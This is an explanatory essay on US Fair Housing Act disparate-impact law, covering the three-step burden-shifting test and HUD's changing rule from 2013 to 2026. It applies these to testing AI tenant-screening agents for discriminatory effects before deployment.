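# Testing AI Screening Agents for Disparate Impact Before Deployment

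## Disparate impact, the three-step test and software that screens tenants

Disparate impact is a ground of liability in US anti-discrimination law. It applies when a neutral policy has an unequal effect on a protected group and the people who run the policy cannot justify that effect or could have avoided it, even if nobody intended it. In housing, the doctrine rests on the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which prohibits discrimination by race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability and familial status (broadly, having children in the household). The Act binds landlords, most of whom now use software to help choose tenants. The newest such software is the screening agent, an AI system that gathers an applicant's records, weighs them and itself accepts, rejects or refers the application. A developer can test an agent before it handles any real applications. What the test can prove depends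 on the three steps courts use to decide disparate impact claims.

Disparate treatment, the more familiar wrong, occurs when a landlord treats people differently because of race, such as by telling Black callers that an apartment is gone and then showing it to white callers. A caller who sues must prove a discriminatory intent or motive. Suppose instead that a landlord rejects every applicant with a credit score below 650, without considering race. If the rule excludes a much larger share of Black applicants than of white ones, the rejected applicants may have a disparate-impact claim. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court described such a claim as a challenge to practices that have a "disproportionately adverse effect on minorities" and no legitimate rationale.

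### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

Disparate impact doctrine began in employment law, with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it openly restricted Black workers to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the departments that employed only whites. When the company ended that policy in 1965, it began requiring a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. On July 2 of that year, the day the employment part of the Civil Rights Act took effect, it also began requiring new employees in every department except Labor to pass two aptitude tests.

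The lower courts found no racial purpose behind these requirements, and the justices did not dispute the finding. They noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Court still ruled against Duke Power because it held that Congress had outlawed practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer could show a business necessity for them. Duke Power had never seriously studied whether a diploma or a test score was related to the work, and employees who had neither were doing their jobs well and winning promotions.

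The figures in *Griggs* also show how to calculate differences in selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer, or the landlord, accepts. In a footnote, the Court cited an earlier finding by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a battery of tests that included Duke Power's two. The selection-rate gap, one rate minus the other, is 52 percentage points. The selection-rate ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 6/58, or about 0.10. For the diploma requirement, the footnote cited census figures showing that 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school, a gap of 22 points and a ratio of about 0.35.

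These are hiring figures, and none of them comes from Duke Power's own applicants. The Court used data on a different set of test-takers and on the state's population to show the requirements' likely effect at one plant. Anyone who tests a screening agent before release is in a similar position because they have no applicants of their own to count.

The Supreme Court extended the reasoning of *Griggs* to housing 44 years later, holding by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. By 1988, all nine federal appeals courts that had considered the question had already reached the same conclusion. In the Supreme Court case, which came from Dallas, a nonprofit argued that Texas's housing agency had allocated too many tax credits for low-income housing to mostly Black inner-city areas and too few to white suburbs.

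Much of the argument was about the wording of 42 U.S.C. 3604(a), which makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny, a dwelling to any person because of race" or another listed trait. A person refuses knowingly, but a rule can make a dwelling unavailable even if its author never thought about who would fail it. The Supreme Court therefore read "otherwise make unavailable" as referring to the consequences of an action. It noted that "otherwise" introduces a catch-all after a list of intentional acts, as it does in the employment statute behind *Griggs*.

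The majority found further support in Congress's 1988 amendments to the Act. One of them exempts landlords who turn people away because of a conviction for making or distributing illegal drugs. If the Act covered only intentional discrimination, that exemption would be unnecessary, since a landlord who rejects someone over a conviction is not acting on race. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2026), a tenant-screening case about criminal-record checks, Second Circuit judges inferred that Congress would not have needed the exemption unless the Act otherwise reached denials based on criminal history.

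Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the whole line of cases rested on a mistake, because acting "because of" race means having race as a reason. He called *Griggs* a foundation "made of sand". The majority replied that the employment and age-discrimination statutes also contain the words "because of", and that the Court had long allowed disparate-impact claims under both.

The majority accepted the doctrine but set limits on it. Besides showing a statistical disparity, the plaintiff must identify a policy that causes it, and a single decision, such as where to put one building, may not count as a policy. Defendants must have leeway to explain the valid interest their policy serves, because the Act targets only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". Court-ordered remedies should focus on removing the offending practice by race-neutral means.

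The Court set these limits because it worried about quotas. If landlords and agencies could lose a case over unequal numbers alone, the justices reasoned, they would start managing their numbers by race, which raises its own constitutional problems. The Texas plaintiffs showed that the agency had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units (other than housing for the elderly) in areas less than 10% white, and for 37.4% of those in areas at least 90% white. The Court sent the case back and warned that it might fail despite these figures, partly because federal law may have left the agency little choice about where the credits went.

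### The three steps

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote the order of proof into a regulation in 2013. The wording has had a troubled history since, and in January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to delete it and leave the subject to the courts. Five weeks later, the Second Circuit was still applying the same three steps. They are easiest to follow with numbers, so suppose that 100 white and 100 Black people apply in a year to the landlord with the credit cutoff.

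At step one, the plaintiff must prove that the practice "caused or predictably will cause a discriminatory effect". Lawyers call this the prima facie case. If 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants clear the cutoff, the gap is 20 points and the ratio is 0.67. The plaintiff must show that the cutoff more likely than not produced this difference. If something else produced it, the claim fails and the landlord doesn't have to justify the cutoff. The words "predictably will" matter for testing because they allow evidence of harm that has not happened yet.

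At step two, the landlord must prove that the cutoff is necessary to achieve one or more substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests. The obvious interest is getting the rent paid. Saying that careful landlords look at credit would not be enough. Duke Power lost with a similar argument, after a vice president testified that the company had judged its requirements would improve the general quality of the workforce. That was an employment case, however, and the Supreme Court has cautioned that the employment framework may not carry over exactly to housing.

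If the landlord succeeds, the burden returns to the plaintiff for step three. The plaintiff can still win by proving that there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the same interest with a smaller discriminatory effect. For example, the landlord might be able to accept a year of on-time rent payments in place of the credit score. If tenants admitted this way pay just as reliably, and the numbers accepted become 62 and 54, the plaintiff has a good case against the cutoff even though the landlord has justified it.

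The outcome of a case can depend on who carries the burden of proof at this last step. The trial judge in Texas required the housing agency to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, and the agency lost because it could not. The appeals court reversed the ruling because HUD's regulation put that burden on the plaintiff. A plaintiff needs to show only one workable alternative, while the trial judge's rule would have required a defendant to rule out all of them.

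### Filters, scores and agents

Most landlords use some form of screening technology, and the share could be as high as 90%, according to Shelterforce (2025), a housing magazine that drew on work by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The products use much the same records. GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), a study by the audit office of Congress, lists credit and criminal history, proof of employment and income, and records of rent payments and evictions. These records are often wrong. Of about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening that the Bureau received between January 2019 and September 2022, roughly 17,200 concerned inaccurate information. Products differ in how they use the records and in who decides what counts against an applicant.

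A filter applies the landlord's criteria. CrimSAFE, the product in the Second Circuit case, searches criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions. The landlord picks the types of offense, how serious they must be, whether charges count as well as convictions, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. If a record matches, the report flags it. The landlord decides whether on-site staff see the whole record or only that one exists, and can still accept the applicant. The court gave weight to all these choices when it held that the vendor had not caused the denial at issue.

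When a landlord uses a screening score, the landlord chooses the minimum, but the vendor decides how to weigh the applicant's data. GAO describes some tools that use machine learning to look for patterns in that data, predict how reliable a renter will be, and give the landlord a number or a recommendation. The law review article *A Home for Digital Equity* contrasts CrimSAFE with SafeRent, whose scores led to a lawsuit after two Black women in Massachusetts fell below their prospective landlords' minimums. One said she had landlord references showing sixteen years of rent paid on time.

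An agent combines a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to interpret and produce writing, with tools for opening files, looking things up and sending messages. Its instructions can be ordinary sentences, for instance that applicants should have steady income and a good record with past landlords. The agent then reads the pay stubs, the bank statements and the previous landlord's email and decides what "steady" and "good" mean for this applicant. Nobody has to specify in advance how to weigh a missing month of wages against a warm reference, which makes an agent harder to inspect than the older tools. An auditor can read a filter's settings, and a vendor can recompute a score from its formula, but the practical way to learn an agent's policy is to give it applications and see what it does with them.

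The boundaries are loose in practice. CrimSAFE's report included a line headed "lease decision", based on the landlord's criteria and the applicant's credit score and criminal history. An AI agent can also consult a vendor's score along with its other documents.

### How far agents have got in leasing

Agents that answer enquiries are already common enough for local newspapers to cover them. *How AI is changing the apartment search* (Swartz, 2026) reports on chatbots around Palo Alto, California, that answer renters' questions and schedule tours. According to *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post about that report, the listing site Zumper has an assistant named Zoe that uses a property's listing to answer questions, RentCafe launched one named Ren in August 2026, and the landlord Essex Property Trust uses an agent named Eva to greet prospective renters on its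 buildings' websites. WKNO's radio item *Landlords embrace AI concierges to communicate with their tenants* (2026) points to a similar trend among current tenants.

Investors are putting a lot of money into software that talks to renters and helps run buildings. *EliseAI, Manhattan-Based Proptech Unicorn, Raises $350M* (Russo, 2026) put the value of EliseAI, which automates work in housing and health care, at $4 billion. Earlier the same month, the company launched Apollo, an agent that *Proptech Unicorn EliseAI Launches AI Agent Apollo* (Russo, 2026) described as aimed at all property operations, from leasing enquiries to repair orders. These sums are not evidence that software is choosing the tenants.

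Most of the public evidence on agents that decide applications is sales material. Enterprise DNA describes an agent that assembles the applicant's file and sends it to the landlord, who has 24 hours to decide. The property manager steps in only when the agent flags something like a borderline credit score. Kolena advertises an agent that extracts and verifies information from rental applications in bulk. Tars' *Tenant Pre-Screening Application Agent* goes further by filtering out prospective tenants who don't meet the property's criteria before the leasing office hears from them. It asks them about income, rental history, occupancy and move-in dates. These pages show that a landlord can buy such an agent today, but there seem to be no published figures on how many have.

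The Tars product also shows why it matters whether a chatbot only answers enquiries or also decides who can proceed. Someone whom a chatbot turns away at the enquiry stage may never appear in the landlord's files as an applicant. A selection rate calculated from completed applications would leave that person out, and could look even-handed even if the chatbot did most of the excluding.

### What a test would have to answer

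In court, the plaintiff has the burden of proof at two of the three steps. Before release there is no plaintiff, so a developer who wants to know whether an agent would pass the test has to gather the evidence that both the plaintiff and the landlord would need.

For step one, the developer needs to know whether the agent would accept one protected group at a lower rate than another among the people who will actually apply to this landlord. If so, the developer next needs to find out whether the difference comes from the landlord's criteria, the records the agent consults, or the way the model interprets them.

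Step two tests whether the factors the agent weighs are demonstrably connected to something the landlord legitimately needs, such as rent paid on time. Neither a small gap between groups nor the agent's fluent explanation of its decision shows that connection.

The third step is to determine whether another version of the agent, or another way of screening, would serve the landlord as well and exclude fewer people from the group that does worse. A plaintiff can take their time looking for such an alternative after applicants are denied, but the developer has to decide where to look, and for how long, before anyone is denied.

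## HUD's disparate-impact rule from 2013 to 2026

HUD adopted its disparate-impact rule, section 100.500 of Title 24 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in 2013. In 2020 it issued a replacement that would have made predictive models easier to defend, but a federal judge blocked it just before it was due to take effect, and HUD reinstated the original in 2023. In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting the rule. It had apparently not published a final rule by early December, so the 2023 text remains in the Code. Each version would have given the developer of a screening agent different things to test.

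### The 2013 rule

The February 2013 rule contains the three steps described above and no special provisions for algorithms. A landlord who uses a model to choose tenants has to defend it the same way as a credit cutoff or an occupancy limit.

Under the rule, a practice has a discriminatory effect if it actually or predictably results in a disparate impact on a protected group, or if it creates or perpetuates segregated housing patterns. An agent that fills several buildings for one landlord could accept the same share of applicants from each group overall while placing most Black tenants in one building and most white tenants in another. A developer who compared only the overall selection rates would miss this segregation.

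The landlord's justification must be supported by evidence and cannot be "hypothetical or speculative". For example, if an agent marks down applicants whose bank balance dips before payday, the landlord needs some evidence that they miss rent more often.

HUD based the rule partly on earlier court decisions and employment discrimination law. Insurers, who set prices by predicted risk, objected, and in 2016 HUD published a further reply to their comments. The main dispute in the next two versions of the rule became whether to include a separate defense for models that predict risk accurately.

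### The 2019 proposal and its defenses for models

After *Inclusive Communities*, HUD asked the public in June 2018 whether the rule needed changing. In August 2019 it proposed a replacement that explicitly addressed algorithms. If a plaintiff alleged that a model caused a disparity, the defendant could have defeated the prima facie case in any of three ways.

A landlord could disclose the model's main inputs and show that none was a substitute or "close proxy" for a protected characteristic, and that the model predicted credit risk or something similar. A landlord who had bought the model could instead show that a recognized company that set industry standards had supplied it and chosen its inputs, and that the landlord was using it as intended. Or the landlord could rely on a neutral expert who had examined the model and found that it was statistically sound and had no close proxies among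 its inputs.

None of these defenses required anyone to count how many people from each group the model accepted, or to look for another model that would exclude fewer people. A developer preparing for the 2019 rule would have spent money on documentation and an outside validation report instead.

Checking inputs one at a time is a weak test of a modern model. An applicant's neighborhood, type of employer and number of past addresses may each be a weak predictor of race, but a model that combines them can come close to inferring it. A screening agent is even harder to check this way because it reads whole documents. A landlord could list "bank statements" and "previous landlord's letter" as inputs, but the list would not show which details affected the decision.

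HUD protected landlords who bought a standard product because it reasoned that a plaintiff could sue the company that made it, and that a win would fix the model for everyone. That reasoning holds only if the company is liable, and the vendor of CrimSAFE was not. With defenses for both the landlord and the vendor, a rejected applicant might have had nobody to sue.

The proposal also said that nothing in the regulations required or encouraged collecting data on race and other protected characteristics, and that courts should not hold the absence of such data against a defendant. A company would therefore have faced little legal risk for never measuring its disparities.

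HUD later counted about 45,758 public comments, compared with 96 on the draft of the 2013 rule. HUD dropped the three defenses from the final text.

### The 2020 rule and its defense for predictions

The rule that HUD published on September 24, 2020 replaced them with a single, broader defense. It applied to any policy intended to predict an outcome, whether or not software made the prediction. The defendant had to show that predicting the outcome was a valid interest, and that the outcome did not or would not have a disparate impact on the protected group compared with similarly situated people outside it.

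HUD gave the example of a lender whose model rejects more Black applicants than white ones. If the model's standard is needlessly strict for Black applicants, those who get loans should be unusually safe borrowers and default less often than white borrowers. HUD reasoned that if they defaulted at least as often, the standard was not too strict and the lender had a defense.

HUD's reasoning can go wrong because it compares the average accepted applicant in each group, while the harm falls on people near the cutoff. Suppose a landlord's agent accepts 60 white applicants. Fifty of them have a 2% chance of missing rent and ten have a 10% chance, for an average of 3.3%. The agent also accepts 40 Black applicants, each with a 4% chance. It rejects 20 more Black applicants whose real chance is 6% but who look riskier because they have little credit history. Black tenants then miss rent slightly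 more often than white tenants, so by HUD's reasoning the agent is not too strict with Black applicants. Yet it has rejected Black applicants who were safer than some of the white applicants it accepted. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The defense would also have been hard to establish before release. A new agent has not yet screened any tenants, so its developer would have had to use payment records for tenants a landlord had chosen by an older method.

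The 2020 text also made it harder for a plaintiff to get that far. It dropped the words "predictably will cause" and required the plaintiff to allege, before seeing any of the defendant's documents, that the policy was "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary" to a valid interest. Someone rejected by an agent would have had to explain what was wrong with its policy without knowing what the policy was. The landlord no longer had to prove that the practice was necessary, only to offer evidence that it advanced a valid interest.

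### What an alternative may cost

The 2020 and 2023 texts differ most sharply at step three. The 2020 text required the plaintiff to prove that a less discriminatory practice would serve the defendant's interest "in an equally effective manner", without "materially greater costs" or other material burdens. The 2023 text repeats the 2013 wording, which requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant's interests "could be served by another practice that has a less discriminatory effect". That wording does not mention cost or equal effectiveness. HUD considered adding "equally effective" in 2013 and decided against it.

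Suppose an agent decides 1,000 applications a year without human help, and a plaintiff proposes that staff review the 150 closest cases for 20 minutes each, which would take 50 hours. The change raises the selection rate for Black applicants from 40% to 48%, and the landlord collects slightly less of the rent due. Under the 2020 text, the plaintiff could lose because the result is slightly worse, or because 50 hours is a material burden. Under the 2023 text, the proposal must still serve the landlord's interest in getting the rent paid, and it probably does.

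Cost still matters under the 2023 text. A landlord can argue that keeping expenses down is itself one of the interests at stake, or that an alternative is too expensive for any business to adopt. Neither HUD nor the Supreme Court has set a figure. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court referred to an available alternative that serves the defendant's "legitimate needs".

The difference affects which alternatives developers can safely discard. Under the 2020 wording, a record showing that each alternative was slightly less accurate or slightly more expensive would have been strong support for rejecting it. Under the current wording, a developer who rejects a fairer version of an agent over half a point of accuracy should be able to explain why the landlord needs that half point.

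### The injunction and the return of the 2013 text

On October 25, 2020, the day before the 2020 rule was due to take effect, a federal district judge in Massachusetts postponed it in *Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. HUD*. Two nonprofit organizations had sued, arguing that HUD had acted arbitrarily. HUD replied that it was bringing its rule into line with *Inclusive Communities*. The judge accepted that some of the changes reflected the Supreme Court's language, but called the rule as a whole a "massive overhaul" in favor of defendants. In particular, he said HUD had not shown adequate support in the case law for the defense for predictions or the new requirements for the plaintiff's alternative.

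This was a preliminary ruling on whether the challengers were likely to win. HUD reversed its position before any court reached a final decision, so it is still unsettled whether an agency could lawfully adopt such defenses if it gave better reasons. In January 2021 President Biden asked HUD to reexamine the rule. The department proposed restoring the 2013 text, received another 10,113 comments, and restored it on March 31, 2023.

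| Version | What the plaintiff has to show about the model | What justifies or excuses the model | Cost of an alternative | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 rule, reinstated in 2023 | It causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect | Evidence that it is necessary to a substantial, legitimate interest | No mention | In the Code, with a proposal to delete it |
| 2019 proposal | It is arbitrary and unnecessary, and directly causes a significant disparity | Inputs free of close proxies, a standard outside product, or a neutral expert's approval | Not materially greater | HUD revised it before adoption |
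| 2020 rule | Much the same as in 2019 | Evidence that it advances a valid interest, or that the outcome it predicts has no disparate impact | Not materially greater | Never took effect |

### HUD's guidance on tenant screening

HUD issued its most direct advice on AI screening, a guidance document on screening rental applicants, on April 29, 2024, a year after the reinstatement (HUD 2024). It announced the guidance on May 2, together with a companion document on housing advertisements. The guidance covers tools with any degree of automation. One of its examples is a model that receives data on people who were and were not evicted, learns which variables are associated with eviction, and applies those variables to new applicants.

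HUD took the position that the Fair Housing Act applies "regardless of what technology is used". Landlords remain responsible for their decisions even if they outsource most of the screening. In HUD's view, a screening company can also be liable if it plays a substantial role in a decision, and providing a score or recommendation may be enough. HUD advised companies to design and test complex models with fair housing in mind.

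HUD seems to have left this guidance in place when it later withdrew other documents. *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents* (Gibbs, 2025), a HUD memo of September 17, 2025, lists nine documents that staff and the public should no longer rely on. The list includes the companion guidance on advertising, which has the same date as the screening guidance, but not the screening guidance itself. The official notice, *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (HUD, 2026), published the following April, lists eight documents and also omits the screening guidance. In July 2026 HUD announced 13 more withdrawals, dated to September 25, 2025. The full list in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) includes HUD's 2016 advice on criminal records but not the tenant-screening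 guidance.

The guidance is nevertheless less useful than it was. It was never binding, and it cites section 100.500, which HUD wants to delete, and advice on criminal records that HUD has since withdrawn. Its discussion of vendor liability was also written before the Second Circuit ruled in favor of the vendor of CrimSAFE. Developers can still use the guidance as a checklist, but they cannot expect HUD to treat compliance with it as a defense.

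### Executive Order 14281 and the proposal to delete the rule

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order's stated objection is that this liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" wherever outcomes differ, even if everyone had an equal chance to succeed. The president told agencies to review their regulations for possible repeal. He also told them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability under any statute or regulation, as WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* notes.

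A president cannot repeal the Fair Housing Act by executive order but can tell federal officials which cases to pursue. In September 2025, HUD issued memos that prioritized cases with clear evidence of intent, according to Government Executive (2026). A screening agent that rejects too many Black applicants because it gives too much weight to thin credit files is unlikely to leave such evidence.

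On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed removing section 100.500 and a sentence elsewhere in its regulations that refers to it. The first Trump administration had tried to replace the 2013 rule with its own. Williams (2026) observed in *HUD Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Regulations in New Proposal* that HUD offered no replacement this time.

HUD's best argument rests on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may not simply defer to an agency's reading. A court can still consider HUD's interpretation, but it can also reject it. HUD therefore argued that its rule no longer provides the certainty it was meant to, and that the text has not been updated to reflect changes in case law. The argument has some merit. For instance, a vendor who read only section 100.500 would not learn how strictly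 the Supreme Court wants courts to examine causation.

HUD is less convincing when it says the regulations "imposed a presumption of unlawful discrimination when any variance in outcomes exists". Under the text in force, a plaintiff cannot win by showing unequal numbers alone, and the Supreme Court warned that the Texas plaintiffs might lose despite having such numbers.

HUD also allowed only 30 days for comments, half its usual minimum, partly because it said deletion "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rule created a presumption against defendants, since removing such a presumption would change their obligations considerably.

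The National Fair Housing Alliance, a coalition of civil rights groups, led the opposition. In *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), the alliance and its co-signers argued that HUD was doing more than deferring to the courts, because it had already said it would not enforce disparate-impact claims. Twenty-four attorneys general also objected. In *Attorney General Brown Joins Coalition Opposing Rollback of Crucial Fair Housing Regulations* (2026), the Maryland Attorney General called the repeal unlawful and stressed that the Act covers the effects of a housing policy whatever its intent.

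The opponents' point about enforcement matters because many rejected applicants cannot afford a lawsuit. Filing a complaint with HUD is free, and the department has investigative powers that a private person lacks. HUD has to apply the rule in its own proceedings until it repeals the rule, but it can still choose which cases to bring.

### The August 2026 supplement

On August 10, 2026, HUD also proposed changing its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The regulations currently forbid recipients to use methods that have the *effect* of discriminating. The proposal would remove that ban, the references to effect in the rules on where to build, and requirements for affirmative action. The changes would affect a public housing authority that uses a screening agent,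 but not a private landlord who receives no federal assistance.

HUD's legal argument is stronger here than in January. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, and that private people cannot sue to enforce the regulations against discriminatory effects. The Court has held that the Fair Housing Act, however, does allow disparate-impact claims. HUD also said that the current rules push recipients toward treating people differently by race, which the Constitution may forbid.

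HUD also cited the burden on recipients, including the cost of analyzing their own impact, but had few numbers to support this. From 2023 to 2025, it gave out about $170 billion in grants and subsidies and counted 500 active and 585 closed Title VI investigations and reviews connected with that money. HUD does not track how many of these concerned disparate impact alone, so the figures don't show what the disparate-impact rules cost or how much discrimination they prevented.

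Private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce these rules since 2001, so HUD's withdrawal would end all enforcement of them. If section 100.500 were repealed, however, private plaintiffs could still sue under the Fair Housing Act.

The supplement reopened the comment period on the January proposal for 60 days, to October 9, though HUD said it would consider only comments about the Title VI changes. HUD does not seem to have issued a final rule on either part by early December 2026.

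### Other federal agencies

Most of the similar moves by other agencies concern Title VI. The Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and HUD modeled its own supplement on that rule. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) describes the final rule that the Department of Health and Human Services issued on July 24, which took effect immediately and without a comment period. HUD has moved more slowly than some of these agencies because it chose to take comments.

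In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. By June 2026, the Bureau had recently rolled back its fair-lending rule and, as a result, withdrawn a 2020 advisory for lenders, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. Regulation B covers credit decisions, not ordinary rental applications, so a company that sells one scoring model to both lenders and landlords could face a disparate-impact claim over its use in rentals even if its use in lending is safe from one.

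In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, including the plaintiff's right to win by showing a less discriminatory alternative. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can decline to pursue such cases, but it cannot remove the standard by regulation or memo. The Fair Housing Act has no comparable passage, but the Supreme Court has read it to cover discriminatory effects.

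### What would survive repeal

The Fair Housing Act and the Supreme Court's reading of it in *Inclusive Communities* will remain in force even if HUD deletes its rule. Only Congress or the Court can change that. HUD acknowledged this in its April 2026 notice, noting that people can file their own suits within two years of the discriminatory act and that courts remain free to hear them.

Federal appeals court decisions would matter more than they do now, and they do not all agree. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park Limited Partnership* (2018), the Fourth Circuit let Latino families challenge a Virginia park that required every adult to prove lawful immigration status. Their evidence that the policy was far more likely to exclude Latinos than other people was enough for a prima facie case. A year later, in *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property Co.*, the Fifth Circuit dismissed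 a challenge to Dallas-area apartment companies that refused tenants with housing vouchers. It read the Supreme Court as imposing a stricter causation test than HUD's rule. The same test report on a screening agent might therefore be enough to support a claim in Virginia but not in Texas.

Repeal could reopen the question of who must prove step three. In *Huntington Branch, NAACP v. Town of Huntington* (1988), the Second Circuit required the defendant to prove that no less discriminatory alternative would serve its purpose. In *MHANY Management v. County of Nassau* (2016), it moved that burden to the plaintiff because HUD's 2013 rule did so. Once the rule is gone, a plaintiff in New York could ask the court to restore the older allocation. The request would probably fail. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court referred to the plaintiff showing the alternative, and in *Loper Bright*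 it said that earlier decisions based on deference to agencies remain good precedent. The Second Circuit also applied the current three steps in its 2026 ruling on CrimSAFE. If the request succeeded, however, a developer that had never searched for an alternative would have little defense.

State law provides a second source of liability that HUD cannot repeal. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act covers housing practices with a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent. A business must show that the practice is necessary to its operation and effectively serves its intended purpose. The decision-maker must then consider whether a feasible alternative would achieve that purpose equally well or better with a less discriminatory effect. California law is as demanding as the 2013 rule on necessity, but it resembles the 2020 rule on alternatives, because a substitute that performs slightly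 worse may not count. Massachusetts's highest court recognized disparate-impact claims under the state's housing discrimination law in *Burbank Apartments Tenant Association v. Kargman* (2016). Some states also require companies to test automated systems.

The executive order directs the US attorney general to determine whether federal law preempts state disparate-impact rules or whether those rules are unconstitutional. HUD, however, stated in both of its 2026 proposals that the proposals do not preempt state law.

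HUD did try to influence the states through funding. It pays state and local agencies to investigate housing complaints, and its 2025 funding guidance limited payment for certain complaints and threatened agencies that enforce protections beyond those in federal law. Sixteen states and the District of Columbia sued in March 2026. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Secures Victory in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026), they agreed to dismiss the case in September after HUD confirmed that it would not enforce the conditions. This is the plaintiffs' account, but HUD said in a letter accompanying the dismissal that the conditions would not apply to 2026 funding and that it had no plans to bring them back.

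Fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance on September 17, 2026, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, states that neither the president nor federal agencies can use orders, rules or memos to change protections in federal or state statutes. The attorneys general promised to keep enforcing the law against unjustified disparate impacts in housing, and named data collection as one way for companies to check that their practices are fair. The guidance creates no new duties, according to its first footnote, but it shows developers who is likely to bring the next case. The signatories include California, New York, Illinois and Washington, and an agent sold to a national landlord will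 almost certainly screen applicants in at least one of the signatory states.

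## Identifying the practice under challenge

Whoever brings a disparate impact case must first name the practice that they say causes the disparity. This is easy when a landlord uses a credit score cutoff of 650. It is harder with a screening agent, whose decisions depend on a model, written instructions, the landlord's criteria and whatever records the agent opens.

### Why the plaintiff must isolate a practice

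The rule comes from employment law. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at Alaskan salmon canneries showed that nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled jobs and white workers most of the skilled ones. They blamed several practices, including nepotism, separate hiring channels and a preference for rehiring past employees. The Supreme Court held that they had to show that each challenged practice had a significant disparate impact of its own.

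The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same idea to housing in *Inclusive Communities*, so that landlords would not have to answer for inequalities they did not create. The Texas nonprofit that brought the case lost on this point when the case went back to the trial court. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Fitzwater (2016) applied what he called a "more onerous" burden than in his first ruling and found no prima facie case. The nonprofit had challenged the housing agency's use of its discretion in awarding credits, which Fitzwater considered too general to count as a specific practice. The Texas Attorney General's Office, whose side had won, stressed that the nonprofit had not tied the disparity to any of the agency's policies or practices.

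The Supreme Court's warning that a one-time decision may not be a policy follows from the same requirement, since such a decision may not rest on a rule that will also decide the next case. A single rejection by a screening agent looks like a one-time decision, but the setup that produced it looks much more like a policy because it will also process the next thousand applications.

Leaving decisions to people's judgment can count as a policy. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a Black employee lost four promotions to white colleagues at a bank that left the choice to supervisors' judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court held that disparate-impact analysis covers subjective decisions too. Otherwise, an employer could protect a discriminatory test by adding a brief interview and saying that the test no longer decided the outcome. A vague instruction, such as telling an agent to look for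 "good" tenants, therefore does not by itself protect a landlord from a disparate-impact claim.

*Watson* allows challenges to discretion, while the Texas ruling rejected a challenge to discretion in general. *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), an employment class action, suggests a way to reconcile the two. The Supreme Court held that letting thousands of store managers decide pay and promotions as they saw fit was the opposite of a uniform practice. An agent that uses one model and one set of instructions in every building is closer to a single supervisor who makes every decision. This comparison is an inference, but it favors the plaintiff.

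### When the parts cannot be separated

Isolating a practice can be hard even with two simple rules. Suppose a landlord rejects anyone who has a credit score below 650 or earns less than three times the rent. Among 100 Black applicants, 40 fail the credit rule and 40 fail the income rule, including 30 who fail both, so the landlord rejects 50. Among 100 white applicants, 20 fail each rule, including 15 who fail both, so the landlord rejects 25.

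Together, the two rules produce a selection-rate gap of 25 points. Either rule alone would produce a gap of 20 points, so dropping one closes the gap by only 5. A plaintiff can argue that each rule causes most of the disparity, and the landlord can argue that neither does. Paetzold and Willborn, in *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*, call the use of two or more screening practices "concurrence" and show how it complicates proof of causation.

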